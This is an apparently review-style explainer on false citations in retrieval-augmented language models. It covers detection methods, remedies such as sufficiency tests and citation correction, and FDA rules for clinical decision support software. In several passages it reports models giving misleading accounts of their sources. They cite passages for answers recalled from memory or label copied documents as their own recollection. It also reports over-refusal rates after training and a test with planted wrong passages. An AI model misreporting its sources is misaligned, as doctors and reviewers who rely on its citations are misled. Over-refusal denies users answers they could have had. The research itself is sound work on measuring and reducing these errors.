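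But a second person also judged the 537 pairs, and on the same topics that person matched GPT-4o in 51% of cases and the original assessor in 31%. Some of the errors that the models seemed to share may therefore have been the assessors' mistakes. Thakur and colleagues found that people overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of passages, and sometimes approved unsupported sentences, perhaps because they knew the subject. The sample contains only disagreements, so it can't be used to measure how often GPT-4o and the assessors were both wrong.

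Another reply is that the checker has an easier task than the generator, because it reads only one claim and its cited passages and doesn't have to complete an answer or supply a citation. A model that attached passage 2 because the format required a source could still correctly identify the passage as being about drug B when asked directly. This argument applies to errors caused by the citation requirement, but not to errors caused by the model confusing the two drugs.

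The most direct test is to have people label a sample of the generator's own citations and measure how many of its false attributions the checker accepts. Xu and colleagues' test set partly fits this design, because its errors came from a working RAG system. Leung, Lumer and colleagues planted the errors in their test, which makes it less informative here, since planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than a generator's own mistakes. Ordinary software that compares drug names and doses could catch some of the errors that two language models share, but it would need a reliable list of equivalent names and units.

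## Can anyone tell whether the model used the passage it cites?

No one can yet reliably tell from a single ordinary answer whether the model used the passage it cites. Researchers can test whether a model follows its passages by changing them and asking the question again. In one such test, six small open models stuck to an answer from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result.

As the Berlin example showed, an answer can read the same whether it came from a passage or from memory. Learning more requires either changing the passages and comparing the results, or examining the model's internals, such as its token probabilities and activations. Anyone who controls the prompt can change the passages, but the companies behind the leading closed models generally don't provide access to the internals.

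### Removing or adding text

The simplest intervention removes one passage p and measures how much the probability of the claim c falls:

effect of p = Pr(c with all passages) − Pr(c without p)

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a rule for a compliance assistant. Under this rule, a decision that cites paragraph 7 of a document counts as valid only if removing that paragraph changes the decision.

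A large change in the answer's probability when a passage is removed is good evidence that the passage mattered, but a small change is ambiguous. Suppose the probability of "Berlin" is 0.99 with document 1, which names it as the capital, and 0.98 without that document. The model may have ignored document 1, or it may have used the document when it was present and relied on memory or another passage when it was absent.

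Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many pieces of text at once. Their method splits the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each one at random. It then computes the probability f that the model would write the same statement from what remains, and repeats this with other random selections. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the results:

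log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if the source was present and 0 if not, and each weight w is that source's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If the other terms sum to −2, including a source with a weight of 4 raises the probability of the statement from 0.12 to 0.88. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough to trace a response about Antarctica's weather mainly to two of the sentences.

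ContextCite estimates which sources caused a statement, whether or not they support it. In the drug A example, it might give passage 2 a high score if the model had adapted the advice about drug B. That would explain the false attribution, but someone would still have to notice that the passage is about the wrong drug.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several limits of their method. When several sources contain the same fact, removing one may change nothing. A supporting source can also score low if the model could have stated the fact without it. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the age, because the model derived it from its own previous sentence. Running the model 32 more times also takes a lot of compute. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents approximations to removing one source at a time that need less compute. Some use a smaller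 model as a stand-in, but the smaller the stand-in, the less its scores match the original model's.

Researchers can also test what leads a model to cite a document by adding text that should make no difference. Wallat and colleagues did this by planting words from an answer in unrelated documents. This method doesn't show where the answer came from.

### Replacing a value

Abbas and colleagues changed a fact in the passages so that the passages and the model's memory would give different answers. Their procedure has four steps:

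1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. Count the answer as coming from the passages if it gives the false value, and from memory if it gives the original one.

The researchers discarded cases in which the value also appeared in the question, along with most answers that gave both values or neither. In one remaining case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967, which is wrong but matches the passages. When the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model answered 1037, the original date, and cited two passages that no longer contained it.

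They put 800 questions from ASQA to each of six models, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | Answers from memory | Share | Memory answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
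| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory and 93% to 98% of those they took from the passages, so a citation gave almost no indication of where the answer came from. Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but Llama did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size. All six models are small and date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

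The rates also depend on how far the false value is from the truth. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and the model might have used the same passage if the date had been right. A model could also recall an answer but then follow a passage that contradicts it. The test measures which source the model follows when memory and passage conflict, so its rates could be too high or too low for ordinary answers, where the two usually agree.

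Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false value but flagged it as doubtful. When the passages gave 2029 as the year *Jersey Shore* ended, the model repeated the date but added that the passages might contain an error. Abbas and colleagues counted its 140 answers of this kind as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The share of answers from memory did not clearly change when the number of retrieved passages went from one to ten, but it did change with the number of demonstrations in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 5.4% when the prompt had no demonstrations, 8.2% when it had two and 12.6% when it had four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model to cite more readily, so it has more citable claims to get wrong. That could explain why there were more such answers, but not why their share rose. The result is consistent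 with the idea that requiring a format makes a model rely less on its passages, but to test this, researchers would need to compare demonstrations with and without citations.

An error in the original procedure had inflated the measured rates. The software replaced values in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that took 2016 from the title then appeared to have answered from memory. Comparison with human labels exposed the error. They disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them because of it. Correcting the error and excluding values that appeared in the question reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

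After the correction, three annotators judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 83% of cases. Most disagreements involved answers that followed the passage while objecting to it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, ran a related test on fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They first asked each model the questions without documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then edited a passage to support a specific wrong answer and gave it to the model under either strict or soft instructions. The strict instructions made the documents the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft ones let the model rely on its own knowledge.

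On TriviaQA questions, the seven commercial models adopted the planted answer in about 22% of cases under strict instructions and 10% under soft ones. All fifteen systems adopted planted answers more often under strict instructions. A model's rate of answering from memory can therefore depend on the prompt. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Abbas and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues counted only questions that the model could already answer and did not score citations. Zhou and colleagues also caution that the answers alone don't show what happened inside the model.

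### Comparing ten detection methods

Value substitution requires the model to answer a second time, using an altered prompt. Abbas and colleagues used its results as labels to test whether ten methods that need less computation could identify the answers that came from memory. They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen answer from memory a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Ties count as half.

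Suppose two answers from memory score 0.9 and 0.4, and three from the passages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer from memory has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the method measures | Methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's predictions at the disputed value | 2 | 0.79 |
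| How they change its predictions over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| How much individual passages affect the claim | 4 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage entails the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| Whether likelihood margins favour memory or the passages | 1 | 0.46 |

The best methods run the model with and without the passages and compare its predictions at the point where it writes the value. If the model gives "1037" a probability of 0.90 without the passages and 0.95 with them, the passages changed little, and the value may well have come from memory. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.95, the passages probably supplied it. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite separately on Qwen2.5-7B, and it scored 0.507, no better than chance.

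The 0.79 is optimistic because these methods were given the disputed value. When the software had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B and choose the most suspicious one, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

The comparison also measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but after the edit it followed the passages in 191 of those. Among the 220, the AUROC was only 0.651. The method is therefore weakest on claims the model could have answered from memory, which are the ones where a reader would most need it.

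### Why did the entailment checker fail?

Abbas and colleagues argue that an entailment checker can't detect when a model answers from memory, because the model chooses a citation that agrees with what it has written. When the passages are unaltered, this limit applies even to a better checker, because any entailment checker compares only the claim and the passage.

But the experiment did not test that situation. The edit had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passage contained the answer's value for none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of its cited answers from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the answer's value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment checker scored 0.532 on the cited passages and gave answers from memory a higher average entailment score (0.329) than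 answers from the passages (0.214).

The poor result is therefore evidence that this checker missed visible contradictions. Three other entailment models did little better, but all four were small classifiers. Abbas and colleagues did not test a general language model such as GPT-4o. A stronger checker might catch many answers from memory that contradict the cited passage, since such answers are also false attributions.

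### Looking inside the model

Dassen and colleagues looked for signs of false attribution in the model's activations at the moment it writes a citation number. In their account, each layer of the network updates a running list of numbers in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the prompt, and a feed-forward network then adds information stored during training:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

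Their framework, FACTUM, computes four scores:

- **Contextual alignment** is the similarity between the model's state at the citation and its representation of the document text to which it attended.
- **Attention sink use** is the share of attention that goes to the first token of the prompt, which they interpret as a sign that the model is combining information.
- **Parametric force** is the length of the feed-forward update, which they treat as a measure of recall.
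- **Pathway alignment** is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they oppose each other.

For instance, if the attention update were (3, 4) and the feed-forward update were (4, 3), the parametric force would be 5 and the pathway alignment would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real updates contain thousands of numbers.

Dassen and colleagues had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its claim. Their best detector of false citations reached an AUROC of 0.715 for the three-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the eight-billion-parameter model. For the eight-billion-parameter model, it caught 69% of the false citations, but only about a third of the citations it flagged were false.

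The reported improvement of up to 37.5% in AUROC compares a score of 0.737 with 0.536 for the weakest version of an earlier method. Perplexity, a standard measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, scored 0.670 without any training, so the gain over this simple alternative was much smaller.

Correct citations tended to have a higher parametric force than false ones in both models. This counts against the idea that false citations come simply from too much reliance on memory, and suggests recall can help a model cite correctly. Dassen and colleagues also conclude that larger models coordinate the two updates differently, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only two models, and in the larger one, correct citations had lower pathway alignment than false ones with one type of classifier and higher alignment with the other two.

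FACTUM examines the model's internals but doesn't detect whether the model used the passage it cites. Its labels record only whether the cited document supports the claim, so a claim that came from the model's training still counts as correct if the document supports it.

### When is a flag worth raising?

A detector can be better than chance and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Let r be the share of flags that are right, and suppose that missing an answer from memory costs c times as much as wrongly flagging a sound citation. A right flag saves c and a wrong one costs 1, so the average gain per flag is:

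rc − (1 − r) = r(1 + c) − 1

Flagging is therefore worthwhile only if r is greater than 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 25% if a miss is three times as bad, and about 17% if it is five times as bad.

In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45% of flags were right for any model, however many claims were flagged. If a false flag and a miss each carry a penalty of one point, 100 flags at 45% precision would avoid 45 points and add 55. If a miss carries three points instead, the same flags would avoid 135 points and still add 55. At that ratio, flagging reduced the total penalty by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7.4% and 2.9% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three.

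Precision is low mainly because answers from memory are uncommon, and support checkers have the same problem with unsupported claims. If 8.2% of claims come from memory, a detector that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest is worth using only if a miss is more than 3.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

It is also unclear what a reader should do with a correct warning that the model didn't use the passage it cites, since opening that passage won't show where the claim came from. How much a missed case matters therefore depends on why the reader cares about the claim's source.

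### Does provenance matter if the passage supports the claim?

Whether the model used the passage usually doesn't matter to a reader who checks it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the sources corroborating a statement are the same whichever model wrote it. Abbas and colleagues object that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. This seems too strong, because document 1 confirms the answer "Berlin" whether or not the model used it.

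Their objection has more force when the passages disagree. Suppose two passages recommend halving a dose and three advise against it. A model that remembers the advice to halve it could cite only the two that agree. Both citations would be correct, but the reader would not learn of the disagreement. But a model that relied on the passages could make the same selection, so checking the uncited passages would be more useful than establishing where the answer came from.

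Whether a model used the passage it cites matters more to people who rely on the system without checking every answer. Suppose a hospital replaces an old guideline in its collection with a new one. A system that uses its passages should change its advice, but one that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose and cite the new guideline for it. Checking each answer against the cited guideline would catch the mismatch afterwards. The hospital could find the problem earlier by editing values in test passages and seeing whether the answers change. This test requires no access to the model's internals.

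But following the passages helps only if they are more reliable than the model's memory. On English medical exam questions that GPT-5.6 had answered correctly without documents, Zhou and colleagues found that it adopted the planted wrong answer 21.4% of the time under strict instructions and 9.8% under soft ones. A hospital with a current, well-checked collection might reasonably prefer the strict instructions, but they would be riskier for a system that searches the open web.

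## What stops a system from citing irrelevant evidence?

No remedy tested so far stops false attribution, but several make it rarer. Developers can check the retrieved passages before the model writes, change what the answer format allows, train the model to refuse, or correct the citations afterwards. Correction works best when the right passage was available and the model cited another. In the drug A example, no passage supports the claim, so the system has to withhold the advice or at least the citation. Some remedies were tested only on questions where a supporting passage was available.

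### Checking the evidence before writing

The simplest check is a relevance cut-off, which removes passages that score too low for relevance to the question. If none remain, the system can abstain. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested a crude measure of relevance, the share of the question's words that occur in the passage. It separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. For unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage, the score fell to 0.573. A cut-off can therefore remove a passage about football but would probably keep passage 2, which is about drug B.

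A sufficiency test checks whether the passages together contain enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a set of passages sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it. The test doesn't require the correct answer, so it can run before the model writes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The passages in the drug A example should fail. Passage 1 names the right drug but gives no kidney dose, a gap that *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes as a missing relation.

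A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. They therefore used a small model to decide when to answer, based on both whether the passages were judged sufficient and how confident the main model was. Among the questions answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. But an answer can be correct without support from the passages, so a system that gives such answers should leave them uncited.

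RINSE, a faster test from Chen and colleagues, adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when taken together. Across six datasets, RINSE scored 0.837 at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence. A frontier model asked directly scored 0.784, and the best of ten earlier methods scored 0.746. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question, less time than any of 12 models took to write a short answer.

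These scores come from comparing two versions of the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without. A working system has only one set of passages, so it needs a cut-off, and a ranking score doesn't measure how many good answers that cut-off would block. The datasets also contain clues that have little to do with sufficiency. In one dataset, the substituted passage usually shared fewer words with the question, and word overlap alone scored 0.941. On the pairs without that clue, RINSE scored 0.776.

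### An allowed "no source found"

Developers can add the value "none" to a template that otherwise requires a source for every claim. Software can guarantee that the option exists, but the model still has to choose it when no source supports the claim. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open-weights models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The table gives six of the results.

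| Model | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Refused despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |

Even the most cautious model answered 40% of the questions it should have refused, and it refused 18.3% of those it could have answered from the documents. The experiment always gave models the option to refuse, so it doesn't show how much that option helped. It also tested refusal of whole questions, whereas a source field lets a model answer a question and mark one claim as having no source. Larger commercial models may use the option better.

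### Marking claims as coming from memory

A system can also let the model cite its parametric memory. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format called RAEL. The model first reviews the passages and states what it already knows. It then lists its references and writes an answer that cites them. Each reference is either an exact extract from a passage or a fact recited from memory with a confidence score. In the drug A example, the model could cite its own recollection with a confidence of 0.6 instead of citing passage 2.

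INTRALIGN, a method from the same paper, trains models to use this format. The model writes several documents from memory, and the target for its confidence score is the fraction that contain the correct answer. If four out of five do, the target is 0.8. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that the model could answer from memory but whose answers were not in the retrieved documents. The comparison method, FRONT, extracts supporting quotations and can cite only the documents.

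| Method | Correct answers | Sentences supported by their references |
|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 48.6% | 31.6% |
| RAEL, by prompt only | 49.3% | 47.5% |
| INTRALIGN | 62.2% | 59.8% |

The last column makes the two methods that can cite memory look better than they are, because the model writes those references itself and can make them agree with almost any claim. Their value to a reader depends on whether the confidence scores are accurate. If a model recites ten facts with a confidence of 0.8 and seven are true, its score is off by 0.1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 for INTRALIGN and 0.13 for the prompt alone.

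INTRALIGN did worse at citing documents when only the documents had the answer. With the 8B model, the extracts supported 44.5% of the sentences that cited them, compared with 68.6% for FRONT. Models also sometimes rewrote a document and presented it as memory, so a "from memory" label, which is the model's own report of its source, can be wrong. Shen and colleagues looked for this on questions that the model could not answer by itself, where a "recollection" containing the answer must have come from a document. With INTRALIGN, 5.4% of the 8B model's references to memory and 10.5% of the 70B model's were of this kind.

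### Binding a citation to an exact quotation

A quotation-bound system requires the model to copy out words meant to support each claim. Ordinary software then searches the cited passage for those words and rejects the citation if they aren't there. This guarantees that the quotation appears in the passage, but it may still not support the claim.

Suppose the model writes "Halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" and cites passage 2, which reads "Halve the dose of drug B in kidney disease". The result depends on which words the model quotes.

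| Quotation supplied | Software's decision | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| "Halve the dose of drug A in kidney disease" | Reject, because the words are not in the passage | No citation |
| "Halve the dose of drug B in kidney disease" | Accept | The wrong drug, in plain view |
| "Halve the dose" | Accept | Words that seem to fit the claim |

A reader can spot the false attribution in the second quotation within seconds, which is a real improvement over a bare [2]. The third quotation is worse because it hides the mismatch. Requiring whole sentences would prevent this, but a passage might name drug B in one sentence and give the dose in the next. Hirsch and colleagues found that extracts can mislead in this way even when every word is genuine. In MS-Agent, one of the research systems they examined, 6.4% of the snippets had lost context they needed.

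In the FRONT results, quotations were less dependable when the documents did not contain the answer. An entailment checker found that references supported 71.8% of the 8B model's cited sentences when the documents contained the answer and 54.6% when they did not. For the 70B model, the figure fell from 72.8% to 47.5%. To catch quotations that do not support the claim, a system needs a second check that compares the two, but that check makes the errors described earlier for entailment checkers.

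### Two changes to a research agent

Exact extracts can also help while a system is writing a report. In AI-Q, the orchestrator normally works from the researcher agent's notes. Hirsch and colleagues replaced those notes with snippets from the cited pages. In a separate test, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Both tests used the same 50 research questions.

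| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Ban on uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each change raised recall by about five percentage points without a noticeable loss of quality. The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so chance could account for part of the gain. Nobody has tested the two changes together. With either one alone, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation still lacked adequate support.

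The ban is attractive because it takes only one sentence in a prompt. It tells the model to omit unsupported information, which is the right response in the drug A example. But the orchestrator can only follow the citations it receives, so if an earlier agent has attached passage 2 to the advice about drug A, the advice satisfies the ban.

### Training the model to refuse

Trust-Align is one of several methods that train a model to refuse when it should not answer. Chen and colleagues class it as preference alignment, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the drug A example, one response might say that the passages give no kidney dose, and the other might recommend halving the dose and cite passage 2. Training makes the preferred response more likely, so the first response, a grounded refusal, has to be the preferred one. Reinforcement learning can serve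 the same purpose by penalizing wrong citations more heavily than uncited claims.

Whether training stops a system from citing irrelevant evidence depends largely on how the developers decide which response is better. Chen and colleagues object that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to recognise what it has already learned, whatever the passages contain. For example, a model that recalls the right dose for drug A would be rewarded even if it had no evidence for it. This objection is sound for rewards based on correct answers, but weaker if the reward depends on whether the passages contain the answer, which Chen and colleagues suggest measuring with a sufficiency score.

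Training can also make a model too cautious. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 3 with information about whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question, the model could abstain more often but gave fewer correct answers. Developers have to repeat the training for each new model, and later training for other purposes can make the model less likely to refuse.

Improvements from citation training may not transfer to new material. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* fine-tuned six open-weights models on answers with citations from WebGLM-QA, a set of questions answered from web pages. For Llama 3 8B, citation precision rose from 73.0% to 83.0% on new questions from the same set. On ASQA, a different dataset, precision fell from 64.8% to 49.6% and recall fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, though precision on ELI5 rose from 46.5% to 52.6%. This training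 imitated cited answers and did not reward refusal, but the results are a reason to test any trained model on the documents it will use.

### Correcting citations after writing

After the model has written its answer, software can replace a citation, delete it or rewrite the claim.

In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) divide the answer into factual points and score each retrieved document for similarity to each point. If a point had two citations, the software replaces them with the two highest-scoring documents. They tested several ways of scoring similarity on 50 questions, and people who knew the subject audited the answers. They report results as changes relative to an unnamed commercial model, "Model C", without correction.

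| Scoring method | Answers passing the audit | Facts correctly cited | Time per factual point (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Keywords plus relevance to the question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| Fine-tuned similarity model | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| A second language model | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

The gains are relative to the baseline, and the test had only 50 questions. Model B scored 21% above the baseline before correction, so the baseline can't have passed more than 41 questions, and a 15.8% gain is at most six more. The best method also varied by model. Correction with keywords and relevance cut Model B's lead to 10.5%, because the software replaced citations that had been right.

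*CiteFix* keeps the original number of citations, so it can't remove one without adding another. For "Halve the dose of drug A [2]", keyword matching would probably choose passage 2 again.

The generate-then-refine method can delete citations as well as add them. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* trained a Mistral-7B model to read each sentence of an answer with the retrieved passages and list the passages that sentence should cite. The table gives the results for answers by Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning.

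| Dataset | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGLM-QA | 73.0% | 81.6% | 72.9% | 69.3% |
| ASQA | 64.8% | 68.1% | 67.4% | 65.4% |
| ELI5 | 46.5% | 55.4% | 43.0% | 42.9% |

In these tests, the method removed many poor citations and a few useful ones. The same entailment model that labelled the training data also scored the results, which could favour the method. As a check, the study also used GPT-3.5 to score the WebGLM-QA answers under revised rules. Precision rose under both models, but it was much lower with GPT-3.5 (from 41.2% to 51.5%) than with the entailment model (from 69.3% to 86.0%).

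Generate-then-refine does not change the text. If it succeeds on the drug A example, the doctor reads "Halve the dose of drug A" without a citation. This removes the false attribution but leaves the unsupported advice, and only readers who notice the missing citation are warned.

Citention, from Buchmann and Gurevych, combines several signals to choose the citations. It adds up weighted scores for the probability that the model would cite a document, the attention the model paid to it and its similarity to the question and answer:

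citation score = w₁ × generation + w₂ × attention + w₃ × retrieval + b

The software learns the weights w and the constant b from examples with known evidence, then cites the k documents with the highest scores. The full version uses three attention scores and two retrieval scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of needed documents cited rose from 78.7% to 91.8% across the four CiteControl datasets. On two other datasets, of scientific articles and government reports, the share of statements supported by their cited passages rose from 47.4% to 69.8%. The method doesn't require retraining the language model, but reading the attention values takes another pass through it.

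These results measure how often Citention finds evidence when it exists. On CiteControl, k was one more than the number of documents needed, so a full list always had room for an irrelevant one, and citing it did not lower the score. Buchmann and Gurevych also excluded unanswerable questions, so the tests do not cover cases like drug A, where citing the top k documents would be wrong.

Of these corrections, only rewriting can remove the advice itself. Zhao and colleagues describe CaLM, which checks cited statements and keeps only the parts it can confirm, and AGREE, which searches for more evidence when a claim lacks support. In principle, CaLM could delete "Halve the dose of drug A [2]", and AGREE could find a passage about drug A. But both depend on a checker detecting that passage 2 is about a different drug, and a checker that wrongly rejects sound claims would remove useful content from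 the answer.

### What a corrected citation says about provenance

Suppose a model recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany but cites document 2, which is about nightlife. Correction software then replaces the citation with document 1, which states the fact. The cited document now supports the claim, and the answer's citation score rises. But the software changed only the citation number, after the model had finished writing, so the claim still came from the model's memory.

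Maheshwari and colleagues report that about 80% of Model C's unverifiable facts were citation errors, in which the model failed to cite the document "from which it generated the given factual point". But their audit established only that the fact appeared in one of the retrieved documents. The model could have taken it from that document or recalled it from training.

Some attention scores come closer to measuring which documents influenced an answer. One such score in Citention is trained to predict how much the answer's probability would change if a document were removed. But once the software adds similarity scores to it, a document can rank highly because it agrees with the answer, even if it did not influence the model.

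The reply, in line with Buchmann and Gurevych's view of citations as corroboration, is that most readers need evidence that supports the claim. This seems right for a reader checking a single claim, and refusing to correct a wrong citation because its provenance is unknown would help nobody.

The reply doesn't apply to the hospital that needs its system to follow new guidelines. Correction could raise the system's support score from 70% to 90% without making the model rely on its documents any more often, so the hospital would still have to test the system with edited passages.

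## What does a false citation do to an audit in medicine?

A false citation can make unsupported medical advice look supported by evidence. A reviewer who reads the cited passage can find the error, but one who only confirms that the source is real and current will probably miss it. In one working medical system, researchers measured a rate of about 8% for one form of this error, in which evidence about one drug or disease is presented as evidence about another. Research so far has measured errors in answers but has not measured injuries to patients.

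### Who checks a medical answer?

A doctor deciding whether to follow the model's advice on drug A for a patient needs a citation that leads quickly to text naming the drug, the dose and similar patients. If the text supports the dose, it matters little at that moment whether the model's answer came from that text or from its training data.

Standard RAG doesn't guarantee citations that link each fact to its source. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper on biomedical question answering, reports that models often combine several passages without marking which one supplied which fact.

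A hospital reviewing an incident needs to know which passages the model received, which ones it cited and whether the doctor opened them. The source of the advice matters more in a review than at the bedside, because the right remedy depends on whether the advice came from a passage or from the model's parametric memory.

A regulator judges a product, so it needs to know how the developer built and tested the system and how often its citations fail across many questions. A few well-supported answers don't provide that information.

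### Independent review in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a category that includes some software. In 2016, Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, FDA has since divided such software into "non-device" products, which are exempt from regulation as devices, and "device" products, which are not. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

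1. The developer does not intend it to process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding how to treat a patient.

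Software that fails a criterion counts as a device, but it is not illegal. In guidance dated 29 January, which replaced a version from 6 January, FDA (2026) explained how it interprets the criteria. The guidance's web page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), still listed it as final in early September. The guidance is not binding, and developers may find other ways to make independent review possible.

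For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the medical information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also show the professional what is known and unknown about the patient. Users should be able to identify and obtain the underlying sources, such as a guideline with its date or version.

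The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

### Can a doctor review a basis that isn't there?

Suppose a developer relies on citations to meet the fourth criterion. The effect of "Halve the dose of drug A [2]" then follows in steps:

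1. The developer presents passage 2 as the basis for the recommendation.
2. The doctor can open and understand passage 2, so the citation appears to make independent review possible.
3. Passage 2 is about drug B, so it gives no reason to halve the dose of drug A.
4. A doctor who reads it closely can see this and reject the advice. The review has worked, although the doctor still has no dose.
5. A doctor who doesn't read it has only the recommendation to go on, and relies primarily on it if they follow it without other evidence. The fourth criterion is meant to prevent this.

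An independent reviewer can still catch a false citation, but only by reading the cited passage. In the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked up a citation's address in only about one in ten answers. Doctors making treatment decisions may check more often, but the experiment did not test them.

The legal effect is less certain. The fourth criterion concerns the developer's intended purpose, so a single false citation probably wouldn't turn exempt software into a device. A developer that knew its citations were often false would find it harder to argue that they let doctors review the basis for the software's advice. FDA's recommendations for this criterion include reporting validation results but don't mention the accuracy of individual citations. A developer could therefore report that the software's advice is usually correct without measuring whether the cited passages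 support it.

The drug A advice might also fail the third criterion, because FDA does not count a specific treatment directive as a recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate, but only when the software meets the other criteria, including independent review.

"Basis" could mean either the evidence that justifies a recommendation or the information the software used to produce it. If the model answers from memory and then adds a correct citation, the citation shows the basis only in the first sense. Parts of the guidance, such as the suggestion that developers identify the inputs used to generate the recommendations, favour the second.

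FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from March, gives an example of software that fails the second criterion. The software makes a specific diagnostic recommendation from information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A dose that a model recalls from parametric memory arguably has the same defect, since nobody can identify the document it came from. But the example is about diagnosis and does not mention language models, so FDA might not extend it to this case.

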